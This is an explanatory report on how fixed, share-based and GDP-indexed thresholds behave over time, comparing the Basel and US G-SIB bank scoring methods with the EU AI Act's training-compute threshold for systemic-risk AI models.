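# Fixed and relative thresholds for designating systemic-risk AI models over time

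## What designation thresholds are and how time changes them

Designation is the legal step that places a bank, company or product, such as an AI model, in a class with extra duties. A designation threshold is a number that determines which ones are placed in that class. Since 2011 financial authorities have designated global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets up a similar class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Both regimes use a number to make the initial selection.

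The quantities these thresholds apply to grow over time. Banks' balance sheets expand with prices and the economy, and AI developers use several times more computation each year to train their largest models. A fixed threshold that covered a few cases when officials chose it may therefore cover many more a few years later. In AI, better methods also make models below the threshold more capable.

### Designating a bank

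Large banks get special treatment because much of the damage from their failure would fall on other people. A bank that maximises its own profit has little reason to count that damage when it decides how much risk to take. If lenders also expect a government rescue, they watch the bank less closely, and it can take still more risk. The Basel Committee gives this reasoning in *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international standards for bank supervisors. The chapter measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so how prudently a bank is run does not affect whether it qualifies.

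The Committee chose a set of indicators because they are fairly simple and, in its view, more robust than the available statistical models of systemic risk. They cover a bank's size, cross-border business, ties to other financial firms, complexity and the difficulty of replacing its services. A bank's score is roughly its average share of the indicator totals for a worldwide sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The cut-off is 130 basis points. Supervisors can use their judgment to add a bank with a lower score, but the Committee expects this to be rare.

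Designation mainly requires a bank to hold more capital. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sorts global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) into "buckets" by score. A bank in the lowest bucket must hold extra common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal to 1.0% of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). The requirement rises in steps to 3.5% in the fifth bucket. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, G-SIBs must also meet a separate standard for total loss-absorbing capacity and plan for their own orderly failure, and they face stricter supervision.

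The Board, an international body of financial authorities, revises the list every November, and banks move up or down. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, Mitsubishi UFJ moved down one, and the fifth bucket remained empty.

### Designating an AI model

For AI models, the threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, using a large body of data. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. FLOP here is a total, not a speed. Because the totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude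 more than 10^25.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more, which is why the formula multiplies by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation.

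The EU threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion operations, used in training. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities is classified as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by individual decision.

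The legal effect is therefore a presumption about capability, which is what the law aims to regulate. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative because the most advanced models change over time, but the 10^25 threshold attached to it stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that the definition must refer to a changing set of models, because a law that meant the most advanced models on a particular date would have named that date. On that reading, the threshold will match the definition less and less closely unless it is amended.

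One reason to base the threshold on compute rather than capability is that compute is known earlier. Capability is hard to assess before a model exists, and the preamble acknowledges that its full range may only become clear once the model is on the market. According to another recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a large training run takes considerable planning, including an advance allocation of computing resources. A developer can therefore usually tell beforehand that it will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the compute figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets, and that compute tracks cost, which keeps the burden on the best-funded companies.

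Still, training compute is a loose proxy for risk. A bank's indicators describe business the bank already does, whereas compute only predicts what a model may be able to do, and capability is only a weak indicator of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is suitable as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, but not as a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

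The duties that follow are less mechanical than a capital surcharge. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data; the European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as one of its markers for that wider class. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under the artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

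- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

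### Four ways to set the line

A regulator that wants a number has to decide what happens to it later. There are four basic designs.

- A **fixed threshold** stays the same until someone changes it.
- A **relative threshold** depends on a model's or bank's position among others at the time.
- An **indexed threshold** changes automatically by a published formula.
- A threshold **revised by official decision** changes when officials judge that it should.

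Real regimes mix them. The EU number is fixed from day to day, but the Commission has a duty to amend it when necessary.

To see how far the designs diverge, suppose five developers, A to E, each train one new model a year, with four times as much compute as the year before.

| Developer | Year one (FLOP) | Year two (FLOP) | Year three (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
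| B | 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 |
| C | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| D | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| E | 4 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

Suppose the fixed line is 10^25 FLOP and the relative line is a tenth of the year's largest training run. The indexed line starts at 10^25 and doubles each year. In the last design, officials also start at 10^25, but they raise the line to 10^26 for year three after seeing three models above it in year two. The new models above each line are as follows.

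| Design | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Relative | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Indexed | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| Revised by officials | A | A, B, C | A, B |

Under the fixed threshold, the class grows from one developer to four, and E joins in year four. The developers' relative positions do not change during this time. D, for example, is exactly as far behind A in year three as it was in year one.

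The relative line designates the same three developers every year only because they all grow at the same pace. If A had scaled up tenfold in year two, to 2 × 10^26, the line would have risen to 2 × 10^25 and C would have dropped out with exactly the same model. A developer therefore cannot work out its status from its own figures alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) calls such a line "frontier-connected" and outlines a version that eases the problem, in which the regulator sets the line from the largest model that exists at the start of a three-month period and applies it to models trained during that period.

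The effect of the indexed line depends on its formula. A line that doubles each year rises more slowly than compute, which grows fourfold, so the class still expands, but later than under the fixed line. A formula that quadrupled the line each year would cover only A, indefinitely. Developers can plan around either formula, but the regulator has to guess the growth rate in advance or tie the formula to a published statistic.

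Official revision produces the most irregular row in the table. C is in the class in year two, but its larger year-three model is not. That may be sensible if officials have learned that models of C's size are harmless, but less so if they have run out of staff. If officials never make a decision, the row is the same as the one for the fixed threshold.

The table leaves out older models. Banks can shrink and leave the G-SIB list, but a finished model's training compute never changes. A's year-one model, at 2 × 10^25, will always be above a fixed threshold of 10^25, but by year three it is below the relative threshold, which has risen to 3.2 × 10^25. Any design with a rising threshold therefore needs a rule on whether old models leave the class.

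### Three changes that are easy to confuse

People often use "technology" to describe three separate changes that make a compute threshold obsolete, and these changes do not all require the same correction.

Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a developer's largest training run uses ten times as much compute after roughly a year and a half. They attribute the growth to more hardware, better hardware and longer training runs, which contributed in similar proportions over the whole period, though the quantity of hardware has recently mattered most.

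Compute also gets cheaper. Suppose the fourfold growth in the example happens because developers double their spending each year while the price of an operation halves. The run that A paid for in year one then costs a quarter as much in year three, so a company with a quarter of A's original budget can cross the 10^25 line. This weakens the argument that the threshold spares smaller companies.

Purchases and prices both push models over a fixed line. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, improves when developers find better training methods, data or model designs. These improvements don't move models across any line, but they make a model at a given line more capable. Suppose that methods in the example double the yield of each operation every year. E's year-three model, at 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, is then as capable as a model of about 2.6 × 10^25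 FLOP built with year-one methods. This makes it more capable than A's year-one model, the only one above the line when the regulator drew it, even though E's model is below all four lines in the table.

A developer could use better methods to train the same model with less compute. According to Erben and colleagues, the industry has mostly used the gains to train larger models instead, so both efficiency and compute have risen.

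Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to cover the most capable models at any given date has reason to raise the threshold as compute grows, while efficiency gains that all developers share make little difference. If the aim is instead to cover every model above a constant level of capability, growth in compute is no reason to raise the threshold, and the regulator must lower it as methods improve. In the example, it would fall to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by year three and cover all five developers. It would also cover C's year-one model, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP but never reached that level of capability because C built it with the old methods. Erben and colleagues warn of this side effect and suggest that a falling threshold might need an extra condition, such as a model's development date, to exclude older systems.

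The AI Act does not fully settle which of these aims applies. Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the threshold, but does not specify whether either should raise or lower it. It does say that the amended threshold should "reflect the state of the art", which fits a moving frontier better than a constant level of capability.

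## Bank scores measured as shares of a global total

The Basel Committee's G-SIB score is a relative measure, and the share that leads to designation has stayed the same since the end of 2012. The equivalent threshold in euros therefore rises automatically as banks grow.

### From a bank's accounts to its score

The calculation uses a sample of banks to represent the global banking sector. The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, a bank's assets plus commitments such as undrawn credit lines), any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and under the Basel Committee's rules each category makes up a fifth of the final score.

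| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the final score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to other countries (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
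| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, Level 3 assets, trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) |

Assets under custody are securities that a bank holds for its clients. Underwriting means selling new shares and bonds for the companies or governments that issue them. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, negotiated directly between two parties, whose payments depend on something like an interest rate. Level 3 assets rarely trade, so a bank must estimate their value with models.

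For each indicator, the Committee adds up the figures of all the banks in the sample. This total is the denominator, and a bank's score on the indicator is:

score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ denominator

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures thus scores 300 basis points on size. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category, using the weights in the table, then takes a simple average of the five categories and rounds it to a whole number. A bank with at least 130 points is a G-SIB in the first bucket. The higher buckets start at 230, 330, 430 and 530 points.

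Since the shares add up to 100%, the scores of the whole sample add up to about 10,000. With 75 banks, the average score would be about 133. A G-SIB is therefore roughly a bank whose score is at least average among the world's 75 largest. Most of the sample scores below the average because a few very large banks raise it.

An earlier edition of the Basel Committee's rules includes an example of a hypothetical bank with total exposures of €2,000 billion. The total for the sample is €80,000 billion, so the bank scores 250 on size. The other indicators work the same way.

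| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 500 (cap) |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |
| **Final score** | | **283** |

The substitutability scores average about 837, but the Committee caps this category at 500. It introduced the cap after finding that the category influenced the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than it had intended. Without the cap, the hypothetical bank would score 350 and fall in the third bucket instead of the second. With the cap, a bank well above 500 can take on more custody business without raising its score. The example predates the trading-volume indicator, but because of the cap the bank would still score 283 under the current weights.

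### What happens when the totals grow

The totals in that example are round numbers. In the actual data, on the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page, the sample's total exposures rose from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. A bank whose exposures stayed at €2,000 billion would have fallen from about 302 points on size to 178. Since size is a fifth of the score, this alone would have taken about 25 points off the bank's overall score.

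The effect varies a lot between indicators. Payments grew by about 86% over the same period, so a bank whose payments stayed constant lost almost half its points on that indicator. Over-the-counter derivatives grew by only about 12%, so a bank whose derivatives stayed constant lost about a tenth. An unchanged bank therefore keeps more of its score if it specialises in derivatives rather than payments.

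Applying the real totals to every figure of the Committee's hypothetical bank gives the combined effect.

| Category | With end-2013 totals | With end-2024 totals |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 302 | 178 |
| Interconnectedness | 234 | 151 |
| Substitutability | 500 (cap) | 391 |
| Complexity | 582 | 466 |
| Cross-border activity | 83 | 51 |
| **Final score** | **340** | **248** |

The bank drops from the third bucket to the second, and its extra capital requirement falls from 2.0% to 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, although its business is the same. (These figures leave out trading volume, for which there is no 2013 total.) Some of the growth in the totals is not new business, because several indicators have included banks' insurance subsidiaries since the end of 2021.

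By the same arithmetic, the 130-point cut-off corresponded, on size alone, to €862 billion in exposures at the end of 2013 and to about €1,460 billion at the end of 2024.

### A stable list

The list has changed very little. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten years of scores, based on data from the end of 2013 to the end of 2022. Its authors work at central banks and at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, but the views in the paper are their own. They count 29 or 30 G-SIBs in every year, and 25 banks were on the list throughout. Two Canadian and two Chinese banks joined during the period, while BBVA of Spain and UniCredit of Italy dropped off.

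The November 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to Yicai's Chinese-language report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, with five banks in the third, seven in the second and 16 in the first. Most changes are moves between buckets. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that this year's two moves raise BNP Paribas's surcharge to 2% and lower Mitsubishi UFJ's to 1%. Three other banks changed bucket in 2025, largely because of changes in the complexity of their business, according to the Financial Stability Board's announcement of that year's list (FSB, 2025).

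The same rules also include a fixed threshold. Every bank with exposures above €200 billion must publish its indicators, whether or not it is large enough for the main sample. Libertucci and colleagues report that the number of banks in this wider group rose by about a quarter, from 86 in 2013 to 107 in 2022, which they attribute to the fixed euro amount. The number of banks above the share-based cut-off stayed almost the same over that period. According to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, raising the fixed threshold to €350 billion would spare 24 banks from reporting. That is 60% of the banks that report only because of the fixed threshold.

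A steady number of G-SIBs is weak evidence that the danger from large banks has also been steady. The scores always add up to about the same total, so the number of banks scoring above 130 can't change much unless business becomes more or less concentrated among the banks in the sample.

### How the scores moved

Scores shifted slightly away from the largest banks between 2013 and 2022. The average G-SIB score fell by 12 basis points, or 5%, while the average for the other banks in the sample rose by 1.5 basis points, or 2.6%. In the constant sample, 18 of the 27 banks that were G-SIBs in 2013 had a lower score by 2022, and 24 of the 34 others had a higher one.

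Complexity accounts for 8.5 points of the 12-point decline. Because complexity is measured as a share of a global total, the score reflects changes at both G-SIBs and other banks. G-SIBs cut their over-the-counter derivatives by 10.5%, their trading and available-for-sale securities by 11% and their Level 3 assets by 2%. Other banks in the sample increased theirs by 30%, 79% and 56%, from a much lower base, so the G-SIBs' score would have fallen even if they had cut nothing.

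To find out whether the rules caused the cutbacks, Libertucci and colleagues compared how G-SIBs and other banks changed after scoring began. They used data from 126 banks in 22 countries, going back to 2010, and controlled for fixed differences between banks and for anything that affected all of a country's banks in a given year. Compared with other banks, G-SIBs reduced their Level 3 assets and securities as a proportion of their size. They also reduced derivatives, though the effect was statistically clear only from 2018. G-SIBs increased their cross-border claims relative to other banks, and they showed no sign of having grown more slowly overall.

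This fits banks' incentives, because a lower score may let a bank hold less capital. The paper does not present the results as conclusive, however. Its figures are from the end of the year, when some banks temporarily shrink the items that count towards their score, a practice known as window dressing. Because scores are shares of a global total, this lowers G-SIBs' scores only if they do it more than other banks. In that case, part of the fall in their scores exists only at year-end.

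### Other banks, the sample and exchange rates

A bank can gain points because its competitors shrink. The sample's over-the-counter derivatives fell from about €640 trillion at the end of 2013 to €503 trillion at the end of 2017. A bank that held €30 trillion throughout would have risen from 469 to 597 points on this indicator. The indicator has a weight of one fifteenth, so the increase would have added 8 or 9 points to the bank's final score, enough to make a bank with 125 points a G-SIB.

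A bank can also lose points because others expand. According to Libertucci and colleagues, the indicators of European banks grew by only 3% on average between 2013 and 2022, much like the bank that stands still in the example above, while those of banks outside Europe and the Americas grew by 141%. Across all indicators, Europe's average share of the denominators fell from 47% to 35%, partly because fewer European banks were large enough for the sample. The shift has continued since. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reported that Chinese banks' combined score had passed that of US banks for the first time, with US scores falling in size and substitutability. We cannot tell from a falling score whether American banks did less business or grew more slowly than the rest.

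Scores also depend on which banks are in the sample, because adding a bank raises the denominators and slightly lowers every other bank's score. If the sample consisted of 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and be a G-SIB, but with 80 identical banks, each would score 125 and none would be. The cut-off therefore makes sense only for a sample of about the present size, which is one reason to keep the number of banks roughly constant. Libertucci and colleagues found that changes in membership had a limited effect on the denominators in 2021 and a noticeable effect on two of them in 2022.

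The Basel Committee points out that when one bank corrects an error in its data, every score in the sample changes, though such corrections have typically been too small to move a bank to another bucket.

Exchange rates also affect scores, because banks report in their own currencies and the rules convert the amounts into euros at the 31 December rate. Suppose that banks reporting in dollars account for a third of every denominator and that the dollar rises by 10% against the euro, with all other currencies unchanged. The denominators grow by about 3.3%. A European bank with 133 points falls to 129 and leaves the class, while an American bank with 125 points rises to 133 and joins it, although neither has made a new loan.

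In 2021 the denominators rose by an average of 14.9%, the largest increase since reporting began. Exchange rates contributed 5.6 percentage points, and much of the rest came from a change in the indicators' definitions that year. The effect of exchange rates on a bank's score depends on its currency. For example, if the euro moved equally against all other currencies, the relative position of American and Japanese banks would not change.

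### Growth that all banks share

If every bank in the sample doubled all its figures, no score would change. Libertucci and colleagues give this example and add that, other things equal, the banks would then matter more to the world economy. A credit boom that enlarged all large banks at the same pace would not show up in the scores. A share-based score for AI models would also stay the same if all the models grew at the same pace.

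The paper tests how much this has mattered by recalculating the average G-SIB score with denominators and exchange rates held at their 2013 values. The recalculated score measures how much business G-SIBs do, regardless of what other banks do. It fell at first, levelled off in 2015 and 2016, and then rose steadily, by more than it had fallen. By 2022, the official average was 5% lower than in 2013, but the average G-SIB was doing more business.

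The paper's other comparisons favour the official figure as the better guide to the danger, at least for this period. The average G-SIB score declined whether the denominators grew in line with the world's nominal GDP, with global banking assets, or with the combined assets of banks and other financial firms. G-SIBs had grown, but more slowly than the economy that would have to absorb their failure. The omission therefore does not seem to have hidden a dangerous expansion in the decade after the financial crisis, but the formula does not guarantee the same for the next decade.

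The denominators also exclude banks that have more than €200 billion in exposures but are too small for the top 75. Libertucci and colleagues include these banks and find that their share of Level 3 assets rose from 2% in 2013 to 14% in 2022, and their share of trading and available-for-sale securities from 3% to 12%. The official scores therefore understate how far these activities have moved away from G-SIBs.

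### Why regulators accept a relative score

The Committee mainly argues that systemic importance is partly relative. It explains in its rules that a bank's failure is more likely to damage the world economy if the bank accounts for a large share of global activity, and that other banks find it harder to replace a larger bank's services quickly. A bank that handles a tenth of the world's payments is hard to replace whether those payments total €2,000 trillion or €3,000 trillion. If all banks double in size, so do the ones that would have to take over a failed bank's customers.

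This argument is strong for payments and custody, where the main worry is that a service stops, but weaker for losses that fall on taxpayers or the wider economy. The natural comparison for those losses is with national income. Comparing a bank with other banks approximates this only while banks and the economy grow at similar rates, so it fails in a boom, when banks as a group outgrow the economy.

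A cut-off set as a share also has an advantage over designating a fixed number of banks, such as the largest 30. With a fixed number, a bank could leave the class only if another took its place. Under the Basel rules, it can leave by reducing its own share, and the Committee expects the number of G-SIBs to change as banks respond to this incentive. A merger can also create a G-SIB, since two banks with 80 points each are below the cut-off but would have about 160 points combined, which is above it.

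Several rules limit the damage when the formula gives a poor result. Supervisors need well-documented evidence to override it. To counter national bias, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to ask for a lower capital requirement than for a higher one, while foreign authorities need a stronger case to ask for a higher one. If a bank's score rises above the highest bucket in use, the next bucket already has a higher requirement set. The Committee also publishes the denominators and the indicators of every bank in the sample, so a bank can work out how a change in its business would have affected its score.

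None of this deals directly with growth that all banks share, since the override is for exceptional cases at individual banks. The surcharge helps more because it is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank whose risk-weighted assets double while its score stays the same must hold twice as much extra capital in euros. The international rules also include a separate countercyclical buffer, an additional capital requirement that national authorities can raise when credit grows too fast across the economy.

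Finally, the Committee can change the method. It used to review the method every three years, but in July 2021 it proposed to monitor it continuously and consider changes only when there was evidence of material problems (reg.tech, *BCBS consults on amendment to G-SIB assessment methodology review process*, 2021). It has since adopted this approach, and the monitoring led it to conclude that scores were too sensitive to year-end figures. On 16 October 2026, the Committee published final changes to deal with window dressing and opened a consultation on the method as a whole (Basel Committee, 2026).

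The United States also calculates a second score with mostly fixed coefficients, so it rises when all banks grow. According to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, six American banks now face higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under the Basel rules, and the gap is the widest on record.

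## Fixed bank thresholds and the American move to index them

The United States scores its eight G-SIBs in two ways, so the same banks show how a relative measure and a fixed one behave over time. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score, a bank's average share of global totals that change every year. Method 2 uses many of the same figures but multiplies most of them by coefficients that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) set in 2015 and has not changed since.

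Large American banks calculate a method 1 score every year, and that score alone determines designation. Any bank that reaches the Basel cut-off of 130 points must also calculate a method 2 score. Each score corresponds to a capital surcharge, and the bank has to meet the larger one. A bank with 120 points under method 1 has no surcharge, however high its method 2 score would be.

Outdated coefficients therefore raise the surcharge for banks already in the class but cannot add new banks to it. An outdated compute threshold, by contrast, adds new AI models to the systemic-risk category.

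The surcharge under method 2 is 1.0% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, and it rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points. Method 1 has the same steps up to 529 points and larger ones above that. Method 2 usually gives the larger surcharge, so its score matters most to the banks.

### From dollars to points

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), the rule that introduced both methods, gives this formula for the coefficients:

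coefficient = weight ÷ (average global total in euros × exchange rate) × 10,000 × 2

The weight is the indicator's weight in the Basel score. For nearly every indicator, the global total is the average of the Basel totals for the end of 2012 and the end of 2013. The exchange rate is $1.3350 to the euro, the average for 2011 to 2013. The Fed doubles the result to make method 2 scores comparable with method 1 scores.

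For size, the weight is 20% and the average total is €67,736 billion, or about $90,428 billion. This gives 0.04423 points per billion dollars of exposures. A bank with $3,000 billion in exposures therefore gets about 133 points for size, regardless of other banks' exposures.

| Indicator | Points for every $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Total exposures | 4.4 |
| Assets held with other financial firms | 12.0 |
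| Liabilities to other financial firms | 12.5 |
| Securities the bank has issued | 9.1 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 0.155 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 30.2 |
| Level 3 assets | 161.2 |
| Claims on other countries | 9.3 |
| Liabilities to other countries | 9.9 |

The coefficients differ so much because the global totals do. Banks hold few Level 3 assets, so $100 billion of them is a large share of the global total, while $100 billion of derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts, is a tiny share of the derivatives total.

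Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods from sources such as other financial firms rather than ordinary depositors. These lenders can withdraw quickly in a crisis and force the bank to sell assets at low prices, which spreads losses to other firms. The Fed weights this funding by type and maturity, divides it by the bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplies the ratio by 350, so a ratio of 40% gives 140 points.

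Unlike the other nine indicators, the funding component does not rise with inflation, because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both rise. Suppose a bank has a method 2 score of 560, with 400 points from those nine indicators and 160 from funding. Its surcharge is 3.0%. If every bank in the world then grows by 20%, its method 1 score stays the same, but its method 2 score rises to 640 and its surcharge to 3.5%.

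### Why the Fed fixed the coefficients

In December 2014 the Fed had proposed using yearly global totals for both methods. Several respondents objected that a bank could then cut its systemic risk without lowering its score if other banks made the same cuts. They also pointed out that a strong dollar would make American banks look more important than they were.

The Fed accepted the argument for method 2. With fixed coefficients, a bank's score depends only on its own business, so the bank can predict its surcharge and knows which changes would reduce it. It can also calculate the score from its own figures without waiting for the global totals.

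The Fed kept the relative measure for designation because it is less sensitive to general economic growth and makes American banks comparable with foreign ones. At the time, the eighth-highest score among American banks was 146 and the ninth-highest was 51, so any cut-off between them would have designated the same eight banks.

The Fed knew that economic growth would push method 2 scores up even if systemic risk did not rise. It considered dividing the scores by the rate of growth but decided against any automatic adjustment, partly because the adjustment would raise scores when the economy shrank and force banks to hold more capital in a recession, which could make the recession worse. It also doubted that a simple formula could remove background growth from all the indicators, which behave differently from one another, without distorting what each one measured.

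Instead, the Fed promised in the 2015 rule to review the coefficients periodically and adjust them as needed. More than a decade later, it has not adjusted them. In 2023 it proposed revising the G-SIB rules, but it never finalized the proposal and is now withdrawing it.

### How the scores moved apart

The effect of leaving the coefficients unchanged appeared mainly after 2019. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)*, a proposal published in March 2026, the two scores moved largely in parallel from the end of 2016 to the end of 2019. From then until the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 score rose by 18%, or 3.4% a year, while their combined method 1 score fell by 3%.

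The divergence began with the pandemic, and a check of the coefficients in 2019 would have found little wrong with them. The banks' total assets had grown roughly linearly since 2009, but they rose well above that trend from 2020, when the government and the Fed were supporting the economy on a large scale. Banks elsewhere grew as well. Method 1 stayed stable because the global totals have historically increased at about the same rate as the American banks' own figures.

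The Fed concludes that part of the increase in method 2 scores is due to the lack of adjustment for growth, rather than greater systemic risk. Method 1 scores alone are limited evidence for this conclusion, because they don't reflect growth that all large banks share.

A comparison with the American economy is more informative, and it supports the Fed. Nominal US gross domestic product (GDP), which is not adjusted for inflation, grew by about 36% between 2019 and 2024. Funding makes up roughly 30% of method 2 scores, so even if the whole 18% increase came from the other indicators, their part of the score grew by only about 26%. By these measures the eight banks shrank relative to the economy, though their surcharges were under upward pressure.

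### What the Fed proposed in 2026

The proposal addresses growth in two ways. The Fed would first divide the nine fixed coefficients by 1.2, a cut of about 17%. The coefficient for size would fall from 4.42 to 3.69 points per $100 billion, so the bank with $3,000 billion in exposures would get 111 points for size instead of 133. In the earlier example, where all banks grew by 20%, the cut would return the bank to its original 560 points.

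The factor comes from the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two scores' growth since 2019. The cut doesn't apply to funding, so it would reduce the eight banks' combined score by only about 12%, before the proposal's other changes.

After that, the Fed would adjust the coefficients every year for growth in nominal GDP. It would take average GDP over the latest three calendar years and divide it by the average for the three years before the rule took effect. For a rule that took effect in 2027, the first adjustment would be:

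2028 adjustment = average GDP of 2025–2027 ÷ average GDP of 2024–2026

If GDP grew by 5% a year, the size coefficient would be divided by 1.05 at each adjustment, falling from 3.69 to 3.51 after the first and to 2.89 after the fifth. A bank that started with 111 points for size would then still have 111 if it had grown as fast as the economy, and 87 if it had not grown.

The three-year average smooths the adjustment but also delays it. Suppose GDP has been growing by 5% a year, jumps by 11% in one year and then returns to 5% growth. Average GDP rises by only about 7% in the year of the jump, so a bank that keeps pace with the economy scores almost 4% higher on these indicators. That increase disappears over the next two years.

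To meet its own objection from 2015, the Fed would leave the coefficients unchanged if average GDP fell. Because the adjustment is cumulative, later growth that only made up for the fall would not lower them. This is a deliberate exception to the relative principle, since a bank that stays the same size while the economy shrinks becomes relatively larger. The exception would seldom apply; nominal GDP fell in 2009, for instance, but its three-year average still rose.

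Indexing would make method 2 scores rise when large banks as a group outgrow the economy, a useful property that the Basel score lacks. If all large banks grow by 10% in a year and the economy by 5%, their Basel scores stay the same, but their indexed method 2 scores rise by almost 5%. A bank's score would still not depend on its competitors, because it would in effect be measured against the national economy rather than against the world's other large banks, as the Basel score is.

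The proposal would also treat funding like the other indicators. The Fed would multiply the dollar amount by a separate coefficient, initially about 23 points per $100 billion, instead of dividing it by risk-weighted assets. The funding component has adjusted automatically since 2015, but it would then need indexing like the rest.

According to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026), JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The change could raise one bank's funding score and lower another's. Suppose a big lender has $500 billion of weighted funding and $1,800 billion of risk-weighted assets, while a trading firm has $300 billion of weighted funding and $600 billion of risk-weighted assets. The lender now gets 97 points for funding and the trading firm gets 175. Under the proposal, the lender would get 115 and the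 trading firm 69.

Other parts of the proposal would replace year-end figures with averages over the year for several indicators and make the steps between surcharges smaller.

The surcharge rule is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish it shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Fed's governors are due to vote on the rule on 10 December. Walker notes that the reform could narrow the gap between American and Basel surcharges.

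### The dispute over the one-off cut

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, supports both the cut and the indexing. Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, argues that only a bank's size relative to the economy matters for its systemic importance. In 1930 Bank of America was the largest bank in the world with $6 billion in assets, but a bank of that size would be a community bank today. Banks take more deposits and make more loans as prices, incomes and the population rise. Waller considers it a distortion if their requirements tighten as a result, and wants the Fed to undo at least some of the past tightening and prevent more.

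Michael Barr, another governor, voted against the proposal. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, says the whole surcharge proposal, including the funding changes, would cut the largest banks' required common equity by 3.8%, or $33 billion. (The statement first gave $23 billion, which the Fed corrected the same day.) Barr supports the yearly averages and the smaller steps but sees no justification for a reduction of this size.

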